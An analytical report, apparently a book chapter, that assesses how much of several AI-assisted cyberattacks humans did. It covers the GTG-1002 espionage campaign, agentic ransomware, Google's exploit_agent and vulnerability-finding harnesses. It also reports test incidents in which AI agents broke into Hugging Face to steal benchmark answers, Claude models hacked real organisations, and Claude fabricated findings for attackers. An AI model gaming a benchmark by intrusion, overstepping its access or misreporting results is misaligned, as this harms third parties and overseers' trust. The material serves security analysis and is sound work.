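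Some indirect evidence suggests that the campaign depended on people being present. Klein told CyberScoop that after Claude listed a target's systems, it did not start testing them until a person had reviewed the list. He also said that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. He offered these hours as evidence that the group was Chinese, but they also fit a system that regularly needed human input, since a fully autonomous agent could have kept running outside them. The operators may have had other reasons for stopping it.

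As the method spread, people usually seem to have kept these decisions for themselves. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted GTG-1002's method. In most of these operations, AI directed the attack or carried it out, while people still set the targets and reviewed what to steal. Anthropic wrote that AI agents performed "nearly all of the work" in one large data theft, but did not say what it had measured.

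### Counting skill

A person can contribute a lot of expertise in very little time. The GTG-1002 operators knew which organisations were worth attacking, how to connect security tools to a language model, and when a result looked wrong. Applying this knowledge takes few actions, but a novice with the same model might have failed without it.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, has better evidence on this than most because it recovered logs of attackers' prompts from machines the attackers had used. It concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. One man used AI to build a bulk-email system and left nearly all the programming to it, sometimes with an instruction as short as "u do it". Measured by actions or time, his share of the work would be tiny. Yet he understood how email providers throttle senders, supplied several of the main design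 ideas, and repeatedly caught implausible statistics, including a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived.

Guru and colleagues gave a risk score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious activity and found that technical skill correlated only weakly (*r* = 0.28) with the rest of the score. This seemingly contrary result suggests that unskilled attackers can also be dangerous. But the score combines the attacker's intent, the model's ability to help and the actual or potential harm, so it doesn't directly measure who succeeded. Claude also graded the attackers' skill, using their prompts and tools. Talos looked more closely at what people managed to build, though in far fewer cases, and its conclusion seems the better guide to how much an expert operator adds.

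GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. Guru and colleagues attributed this to the harness, which let the AI chain the stages of an attack together, rather than to the number of techniques. GTG-1002 used 30, and dozens of medium-risk attackers used a similar number. According to Klein, people had worked hardest on the harness. The feature that made the campaign unusually autonomous was therefore largely built by people, and a percentage that covers only tactical work leaves it out.

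Skill is hard to use as a denominator because nobody has a unit for it. We can say that the operators needed expertise, but not what percentage of it they supplied.

### Counting what would have happened otherwise

Klein estimated that without the AI, the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. By that estimate, the AI saved 90% of the labour if there was one operator and 80% if there were two. These figures match the ends of Anthropic's range, but the company hasn't said how many operators there were or whether it calculated the range this way.

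Anthropic has since made this kind of comparison its main measure. Its 2026 report on misuse defines "uplift" as how much more harm attackers cause with AI than without it, and looks for differences in speed, scale and depth. How much harm AI adds is probably the most useful question for somebody deciding how worried to be, but it is also the hardest to answer, because nobody can rerun the campaign without Claude.

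The comparison also depends on what would have done the work without Claude. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out in CyberScoop's article that the public still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. Software has scanned networks automatically for decades. When Claude starts a scanner and waits an hour for the results, the hour counts as the AI's work, but an ordinary script could have started the same scanner. The AI's contribution there is choosing the scan and interpreting the results.

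The reverse comparison removes the people. Without them, the campaign as the operators had built it would have stopped at the first gate, and without a target it would not have started. So the attackers needed people for all of it, and they may have needed AI to carry it out at this scale with so few staff. The two contributions don't add up to 100%, because a result can depend entirely on each of two things. Splitting the credit into percentages therefore means measuring something else, such as hours.

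### What the critics said

Outside experts were generally less impressed than Anthropic. Several of their objections concern how important the campaign was rather than how much of it the AI carried out.

The most common complaint was about missing evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, noted that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces such as network addresses that let others recognise an attack. A security specialist who writes as djnn made the same point in The Stack, and objected that Anthropic had not named the tools or explained what the attackers stole. Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. That is a decent answer for defenders, but even published indicators wouldn't let the public check the 80 to 90% figure, because they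 can confirm that an attack took place but not how the work was divided. Checking that would require the prompts, the approvals and the failures.

Beaumont also said that the attackers invented nothing new, since they used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders can already detect. Anthropic agreed that the tools were ordinary but argued that this made the case more worrying, because other groups could copy it. Beaumont's point doesn't refute the claim of autonomy, because an AI can use ordinary tools without human help. Easterly's version is stronger because it concerns whether Claude is getting credit for work that the tools did.

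Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) asked how useful so much automation was when so few attacks succeeded, and whether attackers who relied more on people would have done better. Bell put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17%, or three to five of the 30 targets. It is hard to say whether that rate is low, because the targets were well-defended organisations and there is no comparable figure for a human team.

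Klein's estimate of ten people allows a rough comparison. Even if a ten-person team had broken into all 30 targets, it would have averaged three per person, which a single operator with Claude would have matched with three successes. This assumes there was only one operator, and it ignores the work of building the harness and the consequences of getting caught. The group hacked through an American company's service, and that company detected it, banned its accounts and notified the victims.

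Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the operators could get such obedience from models that constantly frustrate everybody else. Anthropic says the operators deceived Claude about who they were and disguised the purpose of each task. Talos's logs have since made this more believable, because most of the attackers it studied got models to comply without any sophisticated method. Claude also did not serve the operators especially well, so their experience may have been closer to Tentler's than he supposed.

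Anthropic admitted that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check every result, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Bell saw a tension between this admission and the claim of 80 to 90% autonomy.

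The two can be at least partly reconciled. Some results are quick to check, since an invented password fails the first time anyone tries it, and the harness tested some of the exploits automatically. Judging whether a document is secret takes a person longer. Still, the AI's share of the activity is not its share of the useful work. If the AI did 90 of every 100 units of work, but half of its units were worthless and all the human units were useful, it did 45 of the 55 useful units, or 82%. If it did 80 units and half were worthless, its share would be 67%. Anthropic has not said how much of Claude's work was wasted, so these figures show only that correcting for waste would lower the AI's share.

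Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that Anthropic was frightening people to get open-source models regulated. A motive like this is a reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the figures are false. So far there is little independent evidence. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, has an entry on the campaign, but *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* cites Anthropic's report for almost every line, so it isn't a second source.

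### When only the finished product survives

Anthropic could read what the attackers had asked its model to do, but investigators usually have much less evidence. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that it had for the first time identified attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. It worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. Google told the tool's maker, and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own mistakes probably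 also interfered with the exploit's use.

Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not believe the model was its own Gemini. It cited no record of the criminals' prompts. Its evidence came from the script, which had many tutorial-style explanations, a tidy, textbook layout, and an invented severity score. SiliconANGLE called this the first "confirmed" case, which is a little stronger than Google's wording.

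These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the text of the script. They are much weaker evidence about who found the flaw, and Google gave no estimate of the human share. Imagine that a similar script for Kennelbook turned up, with the same chatty explanations and a made-up score. At least four histories would fit:

- A person found the missing length check and asked a model to write the exploit.
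- A person wrote a working exploit and asked a model to tidy it up and document it.
- A person suspected the booking page, and a model found the flaw there and wrote the exploit.
- An agent searched hundreds of programs by itself, found the flaw and wrote the exploit.

Bayes' rule shows why we can't tell from the script which of the four histories is true. The odds of one history over another after seeing evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under the first history than under the second. Suppose tutorial-style explanations appear in 90% of exploits that a model writes and in 1% of those that people write alone. Finding them multiplies the odds of AI involvement by 90. But if they are equally common in all four histories, the ratio between any two is 1, and finding them doesn't change the odds.

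The invented score adds a little evidence about how much of the work the AI did. It suggests that people put little effort into editing the script, because anyone who read it carefully before the criminals prepared to use it would probably have removed the score. But people may still have spent weeks looking for the flaw.

Google also argued that the type of flaw pointed to discovery by a model, but it only makes a fuzzer an unlikely discoverer and doesn't show whether a model or a person found the flaw. The programmer had written a mistaken assumption about whom to trust into the code, and the program ran normally, so a fuzzer that detects crashes would have missed it. Language models are fairly good at noticing when code contradicts its programmer's intention, but so are people. Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, a post by a security practitioner,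 credits the model with discovery work that used to require a competent human auditor. That may well be right, but such an auditor could then also have found this flaw.

Stylistic clues will probably become less useful. Attackers can delete the explanations, and a person could add some to make handwritten code look machine-made. According to the same post, some malware already contains AI-written filler as camouflage. Google could recognise this exploit partly because its makers were careless. More careful criminals may have used AI earlier without anyone noticing, so this is the first case Google identified but not necessarily the first that occurred.

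A finished product can also make the human share of the work look far larger than it was. When the security firm Check Point found a sophisticated piece of malware called VoidLink, it seemed to be the work of a large and well-funded team. Its developer then accidentally exposed the project's files, which included a schedule of more than 30 weeks for three teams that did not exist. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), one person had probably directed an AI model that wrote both the plan and the code, and had a working version of more than 88,000 lines within about a week. The files didn't contain the full conversation with the model, but they showed that the developer had supplied an initial design and some existing code, which nobody could have learned from the malware alone. Check Point says it almost never gets such a view of how malware was developed.

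An AI company's records can settle some questions that the evidence from an attack leaves open. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity concluded that a hacking group it calls UTA0388 was using language models, based on the group's fast pace, the variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reported that Volexity acknowledged no single piece of evidence proved this. That month, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with the group's. In at least one case, the email address used for an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI could also see that the accounts had used its model to help with phishing and scripts, which is narrower than running whole intrusions.

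An AI company could publish more about how much of the work humans did without helping other attackers. For GTG-1002, Anthropic could release how many times the AI stopped for approval, how many of its proposals the operators rejected or changed, and how many of its claimed findings turned out to be false. These counts wouldn't expose a victim or a technique, but they also wouldn't cover what the operators did outside Claude, including most of the thinking behind their choice of targets.

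## Intrusions said to have had no human operator

People approved the major steps of the GTG-1002 campaign, which had earlier been claimed as a first. Between July and November 2026, companies disclosed several intrusions that apparently had no such approval. The security firm Sysdig described a ransomware attack carried out by an AI agent. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, found an agent in its systems that turned out to be running OpenAI's models. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations during tests, and Google reported a criminal tool that wrote exploits and launched them by itself. Researchers or journalists called three of these a first of some kind. Their claims conflict less than they seem to, because "no human operator" can mean different things.

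### Three meanings of "no human operator"

The phrase can mean that nobody steered the attack once it was under way, that nobody chose the victim, or that nobody intended an attack at all. Three invented cases involving Kennelbook show the difference:

- A thief tells an agent to extort money from one particular practice, then goes to bed. Nobody steers the attack, but the thief chose the victim and intended the crime.
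- A thief tells an agent to extort money from any practice it can get into. Nobody steers the attack or chooses the victim, but the thief still intends a crime.
- A lecturer sets an agent an exercise on a test copy of Kennelbook. The agent breaks into the server of the company that wrote the exercise and takes the answers. Nobody steered it, chose that company or intended an attack.

Each example removes one more human contribution, but real cases don't have to follow that order. For example, a security tester who mistypes an address could direct every step of a break-in at the wrong practice without intending to attack it.

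The WannaCry worm already spread without anyone steering it or picking individual victims, so a claimed first also needs evidence that the system adapted.

### Criminals who left the attack to an agent

Ransomware is malicious software that makes a victim's data unusable so that criminals can demand payment. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) described what Sysdig considers the first documented case of "agentic" ransomware, an extortion operation that a language model ran from start to finish. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the attacker.

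The agent entered one server through a publicly known vulnerability, collected passwords there, and then moved to its real target, a company's production database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and whole databases, and left a ransom demand. Clark's mentions of a "jail" and "planted" text suggest that the first server was a decoy set up to observe attackers, although he doesn't say so. He describes the database server as the victim's.

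The best evidence that a model did the hands-on work is how quickly the agent dealt with failure. After one login failed, it took 31 seconds to diagnose the problem and send a working 15-line fix. It sent more than 600 pieces of code in a short period, many with comments explaining each step's purpose. It also acted on plain-language text in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. A person would have struggled to work at that pace, and a fixed script could not have diagnosed the failures.

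The speed is weaker evidence that nobody was supervising. An operator could have approved the move from one server to the next, as the GTG-1002 operators did between stages, without leaving any mark in the code. Sysdig could not rule this out because it could not see the agent's instructions or settings.

The agent's mistakes may be better evidence of how closely a human supervised it. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the encrypted records even by paying. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation. If the model had reproduced it from its training data, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address also belongs to an active wallet with 737 transactions, so the criminal may have supplied it, and Clark could not tell where it came from. A criminal who was checking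 the agent's work and hoped to build a business on ransoms would probably have saved the key, but one who never planned to return the data would have had no reason to.

The security company ZeroFox expects this sort of failure to be common because such agents write unreliable code that is likely to produce broken extortion demands.

People did more before the attack than the phrase "end-to-end" implies. According to HSToday's *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, Clark later told CyberScoop that a human had "set up and pointed the operation", provided its servers and chosen a victim. The agent also had an administrator's password for the target database. Sysdig did not see the agent collect it and does not know where it came from. Silicon Canals, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, states that a human supplied the credentials. If so, the criminal gave the agent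 a way into the database as well as a goal, and getting access is the most difficult part of some intrusions.

ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* concluded that the attack "still needed a human in the loop". The phrase does not quite fit, because it normally refers to someone who takes part while the system is running, and Clark described a person who prepared the operation and then, as far as anyone can tell, left it alone. Aaron Walton, an analyst quoted in Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), made the fairer objection that a human still directs the model. He also thought the operation looked unskilled.

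Criminals can also let an agent choose their victims. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran the Chinese model DeepSeek as an agent that searched for targets and started attacks without human intervention. However, the confirmed damage came from exploitation that the attacker did by hand. This agent had more freedom to choose targets than JADEPUFFER's did, but it apparently achieved less.

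Google's case came in November. Its Threat Intelligence Group had found a tool called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The tool monitored security fixes to popular web software, inferred what each one repaired, then wrote an exploit and launched it. According to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), it could do so without human approval. The server also held data stolen from victims.

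Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believed no human was involved "at any stage of the intrusion". The statements he and others quote from Google are narrower. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst there, told Information Age that this was the first example her group had identified of an attacker using language models to automate finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to get into organisations. The server also held scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and keeping access to a machine. Vanderlee's statement does not cover who ran those scripts, so a person may have taken over once the exploit worked.

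It is also unclear how well the tool worked. Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had entered with it, and some AI-written exploits failed (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The stolen data shows that somebody got into some victims' systems, but not that exploit_agent did it every time. Otto illustrates how unreliable automatic exploit-writing can be. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most of them did not work. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, carefully described the system to Information Age as going from a published fix to an "attempted break-in" without a person steering each step.

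People certainly set up exploit_agent. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that a Russian comment in its configuration file tells the user to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat". Google inferred from such comments that the operators spoke Russian, but it named no group or state. It is less clear whether a person chose the victims. The data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, so the operator probably chose at least the country and the sectors. But a list of victims can also reflect which sites happened to be running outdated software.

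CyberScoop's headline calls the attack "fully automated", while Google announced an era of "autonomous" attacks. "Automated" may be the more accurate word for exploit_agent, because its designers fixed the order of the steps and the models exercised judgement mainly within each one. JADEPUFFER's agent seems to have had more choice about what to do next, since it abandoned approaches that failed and decided for itself which databases were most worth destroying.

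### Tests that reached real companies

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. According to the statement ITPro quoted, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had reduced their refusals of cyber tasks for testing.

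OpenAI was running the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn a reported vulnerability into an exploit (Willison, 2026). According to Lex's blog post *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident* (2026), the models worked out that the best way to do well on the test was to break into Hugging Face's database and take the solutions. People at OpenAI had set the goal of doing well on the benchmark, but nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a victim.

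Otto wrote that the intrusion did not appear to be aimed at specific targets. If Lex's account is right, the agents had a definite reason to enter this company and no other, so the intrusion did have a target, although no person selected it.

The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the passwords or keys that Hugging Face's services use. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. OpenAI's technical report adds that the models also attacked systems inside OpenAI. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions over roughly four and a half days. That averages one every 22 seconds, so it is very unlikely that a person approved each one. OpenAI said that it identified its models as the cause "after investigating", so it seems that nobody there had knowingly approved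 the intrusion.

This is the best documented of the four cases. Hugging Face concluded that an agent was responsible before it knew who owned the agent. It later published a 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) described as an account of "the first significant autonomous AI hack". OpenAI then published its own report. Hugging Face was the victim and OpenAI owned the attacking system, so they have different interests, and their agreement is stronger evidence than either account alone.

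OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to look for similar accidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, according to TechSpot. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a specially prepared system to retrieve hidden text. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration in another company's test environment had left them connected, and that Anthropic had deliberately turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks. By September it had disclosed a fourth incident.

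Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate reflects the quality of the test environments as well as the models' behaviour, because Anthropic reviewed every run in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet, and most of those models may never have encountered a real system. The rate is therefore not the probability that a Claude model attacks a real company when it gets the chance.

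Human intention played a larger part here than at Hugging Face. Anthropic's staff wanted the models to break into something, and the mistake was that some of the systems were real. OpenAI's staff had also asked for exploits, but only as answers to test questions, and the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers without solving the problems.

What the models had been told does not entirely excuse their behaviour. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged that behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic most wanted a model to recognise a real target and stop without being prompted, which the models did not always do. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff for an investigation.

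Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, reported that defects in test environments had caused similar incidents at Google and Meta. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so the connection was not the result of a misconfiguration.

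### The four cases compared

| | JADEPUFFER | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | A criminal | OpenAI staff, who set a benchmark task | Anthropic staff, who set break-in exercises | A criminal |
| Who chose the victim | The criminal | No person; the models did, by Lex's account | No person deliberately chose a real one | Unclear; the operator probably chose the country and sectors |
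| Who built the system | An unknown operator, with an unknown model | OpenAI | Anthropic, using another company's test environment | Unknown developers, probably Russian-speaking, with several models |
| Whether anyone approved steps | No sign of it, but Sysdig could not see the set-up | No sign of it | No sign of it; Anthropic found the incidents in a later review | Not for writing and launching exploits |
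| What the agent reached | A production database server, which it damaged | Some internal datasets and service credentials | Real systems of several organisations | Unspecified; the server held stolen data |
| Public evidence | Captured code and timings | Reports from both the victim and OpenAI | Anthropic's own reports, with METR to investigate | Google's report, without a count of successes |
| Outside doubts | People prepared the attack; such agents are unreliable | It was a failure of containment more than an attack | The models acted on prompts; possible marketing | Costello speaks only of an attempted break-in |

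On this evidence, JADEPUFFER probably ran without human steering, but a person chose the victim and intended the crime. The same is true of exploit_agent up to the point of entry, though there is some doubt about how it got its victims. The Hugging Face intrusion fits all three meanings of "no human operator". Anthropic's incidents come close, but its staff had asked for a kind of break-in.

A criminal can thus give an agent a goal and leave the technical work to it, which is how most people would picture an autonomous attack. In the Hugging Face intrusion, people gave the agents a goal that did not involve attacking anyone outside, and the agents themselves resorted to the attack to achieve it. Calling both "autonomous" hides a difference that matters for prevention. Police could in principle deter the criminal, but the threat of prison would not have prevented an intrusion that no one at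 OpenAI knew was coming.

### Whether a test accident is an attack milestone

People who track AI security capabilities disagree about whether the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases should be listed alongside crimes. The answer affects the date of the milestone and which company it is attributed to.

One reason to include OpenAI's agents is that they entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and the company had to find them, remove them and work out what they had taken. That makes the event an intrusion, whatever the motive. Nobody had weakened Hugging Face's defences for the test or planted a flaw for the agents to find, so the intrusion is better evidence of ability than success on a practice target would be. In one respect the agents did more than JADEPUFFER's, since no person pointed them at a victim. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reported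 that OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

On this view, the missing safeguards are not a serious objection. Safeguards affect whether a model complies with requests to attack, but they don't make it more skilled. Some criminals can also avoid safeguards by using models that no company supervises. The operator of exploit_agent had connected it to both locally hosted and commercial models.

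The case against starts from the usual meaning of "attack". McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, argues that the Hugging Face breach was "more of a containment story than an attacker story". It raises the question of why a test environment failed to contain the models, much as an escaped virus raises questions about the laboratory. OpenAI's agents also had advantages that ordinary criminals lack. One of the models was not available to the public, and the company had reduced the refusals of both. JADEPUFFER's clumsy extortion is better evidence of what attackers could do in July 2026 than a test of an unreleased model.

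Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* also objects that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's hacks would have happened without prompting. This is true but proves little, because someone prompted JADEPUFFER's agent too. The strength of the objection depends on how much the prompt specified. It is stronger against Anthropic's cases, because Anthropic's models had been told to break into systems, whereas the instructions in OpenAI's test did not name Hugging Face as a target.

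Constellation Research also asks whether such disclosures are partly marketing, since admitting that a model is a dangerous hacker also advertises its capability. The suspicion is reasonable for Anthropic's incidents, which rest mostly on Anthropic's own records until METR reports. It fits the Hugging Face incident less well, because Hugging Face, the victim, went public first and OpenAI admitted its role afterwards. The publicity has also hurt OpenAI, which California has since sued over its agents' hacking, according to CyberScoop.

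The Hugging Face intrusion is better counted as a milestone in what AI agents can do, not in what criminals do with them. It shows that agents can break into a well-known technology company without a person steering them or choosing the victim, even though some refusals had been switched off. It is much weaker evidence of how soon criminals will manage the same thing, which depends on when they get comparable models and how well safeguards hold. Anthropic's incidents deserve less weight as a milestone because the exercise set the goal of breaking in and a configuration error made real systems reachable.

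### How several events can each be first

Two events can both be firsts if they meet different definitions. JADEPUFFER is arguably the first documented ransomware operation run by an AI agent. The Hugging Face intrusion is arguably the first publicly known case of agents breaking into a major company that no person had chosen as a target. Google's claim for exploit_agent concerns attackers who automated everything from finding a vulnerability to using it. These claims are compatible with each other and with Anthropic's claim for GTG-1002, which was about espionage and allowed for human approvals.

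Whether an intrusion counts as fully autonomous depends heavily on the conditions it must meet. In September 2026, two months after the JADEPUFFER and Hugging Face disclosures, Google still had not observed a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack in the wild, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. A reader of Sysdig's July report might have thought Google was plainly wrong.

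At least three explanations are possible. Google may have meant only attacks its own analysts had seen, as Vanderlee's phrase "that we identified" suggests. It may have excluded Hugging Face because OpenAI is not a criminal or a hostile state. It may have excluded JADEPUFFER because a person chose the victim and perhaps supplied a password, or because the agent used vulnerabilities others had already described. The last reason would fit the wording of the November claim, which includes finding the vulnerability.

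Even that condition is less demanding than it sounds. For exploit_agent, "finding" a vulnerability meant working out what a published fix had repaired, so the flaw was not a zero-day and only organisations that had not installed the fix were exposed. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's group, told reporters that attackers were still mostly targeting known, unfixed problems, only faster and on a larger scale. A stricter definition that required a zero-day would exclude exploit_agent.

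Ranking by harm would change the order again. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in print-management software made by the Australian company PaperCut. Four days after the flaws became public, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and the security company GreyNoise believes the attackers used language models to build their exploits, as Riley reported. None of the four cases in the table has a confirmed reach nearly that large. But Google did not present the campaign as the first attack without a human in the loop, and a campaign directed by people can also do a great deal of damage.

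It is also hard to tell which intrusion came first, because companies may not have disclosed them in the order they happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, after OpenAI's admission, but it came from a search through old test runs, and one of those incidents could be older than the Hugging Face intrusion. Sysdig observed some of JADEPUFFER's behaviour in sessions weeks apart, so the operation probably began well before Sysdig's report of 1 July. Google learned of exploit_agent because its operators had left a server exposed. More careful operators could have been running something similar for months, in which case the first such attack has not been reported.

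## A general model or a system built for the task

Google's exploit_agent used several language models, but its developers fixed the order of its steps. Credit is just as hard to assign when an AI system finds a vulnerability. If a firm announces that AI found Kennelbook's missing length check, the credit could belong to the model, to the harness around it, or to the experts who designed the harness. The answer affects what readers can predict from the finding, because a better model helps everyone who can rent it, on any program, whereas a harness designed for booking software may be useless for anything else.

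### What a harness supplies

A harness for finding vulnerabilities can supply up to five things:

| Part of the harness | What it might do for Kennelbook | What a person would do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of files | Start with the booking form and skip the colour scheme | Judge where flaws are likely |
| Search tools | List every function that handles the animal's name | Look these up by hand |
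| Parallel runs | Start 100 agents on different files | Spend more hours on the same work |
| Checks on output | Submit the 300-character name and watch for a crash | Confirm that the flaw is real |
| Filtering | Drop duplicates and trivial flaws | Judge which findings are worth reporting |

Automating file selection and filtering replaces human judgement most directly, because experienced researchers rely on intuition for both, while search tools mostly save time. An automated check replaces judgement only where the result is unambiguous. For example, software can establish that Kennelbook crashes, but not whether the crash matters.

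Parallel runs also save time, and enough of them can make it unnecessary to judge where to look. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, explained this in the podcast episode *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2026). He thought he would still beat the model on 300 lines of self-contained code, but the model can read every file in the Linux kernel, so it hardly matters if half its effort is wasted.

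The judgement in a harness can come from a rule an expert wrote or from the model. If the harness starts with Kennelbook's booking form because an engineer wrote a rule about web forms, the engineer deserves some of the credit, but the model gets that credit if the harness starts there because the model rated every file for risk.

Filtering throws away real flaws, which announcements rarely mention. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on the same production program and had each model recheck its own reports. A later review found that 680 of the 1,232 reports the models had explicitly rejected were correct. Some of these were duplicates, but the models still lost 455 real findings entirely, compared with 3,979 they kept. Both totals count a flaw once for each run that found it.

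### From a pipeline to a plain loop

One of the heavier harnesses belongs to the security company Intruder. Its engineer Pizzey, in *A 0-day vending machine*, described in June 2026 how the company had searched the 200 most popular plugins for WordPress, the website software. The pipeline had five stages:

1. Joern, a conventional code-analysis tool, used Intruder's rules to find the places where a stranger's input enters a plugin.
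2. Joern cut out the code that handles each input and dropped the pieces it could show to be safe.
3. Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model, discarded the pieces that looked uninteresting.
4. Claude Opus, a stronger one, judged whether the rest were exploitable.
5. Another agent wrote an exploit and tried it on a test copy.

The first notable result was a flaw in Creative Mail, a plugin with more than 300,000 users. The flaw let a stranger read the website's database if a second popular plugin was also installed. Pizzey wrote that the work had run from discovery to exploitation with "no human in the loop". That may be true of the run itself, but Intruder's staff had chosen the plugins, decided to look for flaws that need no account, written Joern's rules and designed the method for splitting up the code to find particular kinds of vulnerability.

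Pizzey argues that models do poorly when simply pointed at a large code base, which would make the harness essential. But he gives no measured comparison, cost or count of false alarms. Another researcher had already reported the flaw, so Intruder's report was a duplicate.

Other WordPress projects have published larger numbers. Researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security built a pipeline in three days that found more than 300 critical zero-days in 72 hours, at about $20 each, according to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*. The researchers verified every finding by hand, and the price appears to cover only model usage. Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) credits the company's PRISM system with 88 published vulnerabilities in 30 days, found "purely autonomously". But the post also says an AI-assisted tool has "helped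 us" sort PRISM's output, so people probably took part in the sorting.

Forescout, another security company, tried a light and a heavy approach in 2026 on OpenNDS, open-source software behind the login pages of many public Wi-Fi networks. For the light approach, it gave eight models a single prompt, a command line and some analysis tools, and ran each five times on an old version with known flaws. The prompt asked only for flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely. Five of the 40 runs found such a flaw, and three of those five used Claude Opus 4.6. Forescout classed 28 runs as false positives and the other seven as misses. One of the Opus runs found a zero-day that Forescout's analysts had overlooked.

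For the heavy approach, Forescout analyzed the latest version with RAPTOR, an open-source framework that combines Claude Code agents with conventional code scanners. RAPTOR raised 72 alerts and discarded 66 itself. Another agent, which could test the remaining six against a running copy, rejected four, and the other two were zero-days.

RAPTOR missed the zero-day that the single prompt had found, although the latest version still contained it. Its scanners cannot follow data from C code into Bash scripts, so they never flagged it. Forescout then added its own rules and found another flaw of the same kind. The two approaches aren't strictly comparable, because they used different versions and the single prompt excluded lesser flaws. Still, this case shows that a harness can keep a model from finding a flaw it could otherwise find.

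Carlini's method is much simpler. The model first rates each source file from 1 to 5, and a short script skips the low-rated ones. For each remaining file, the script starts Claude Code with the same request to find a vulnerability and suggests that file as a starting point. A second copy of the model then tests each report on a clean installation. This catches a common mistake in which an agent adds a login bypass while debugging and much later reports it as a flaw. Carlini checks the most serious findings himself.

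With Claude Opus 4.6, this loop found the first critical flaw in the history of Ghost, a widely used publishing system. The prompt did not explain any type of vulnerability. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that the same model, without a custom harness, had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software.

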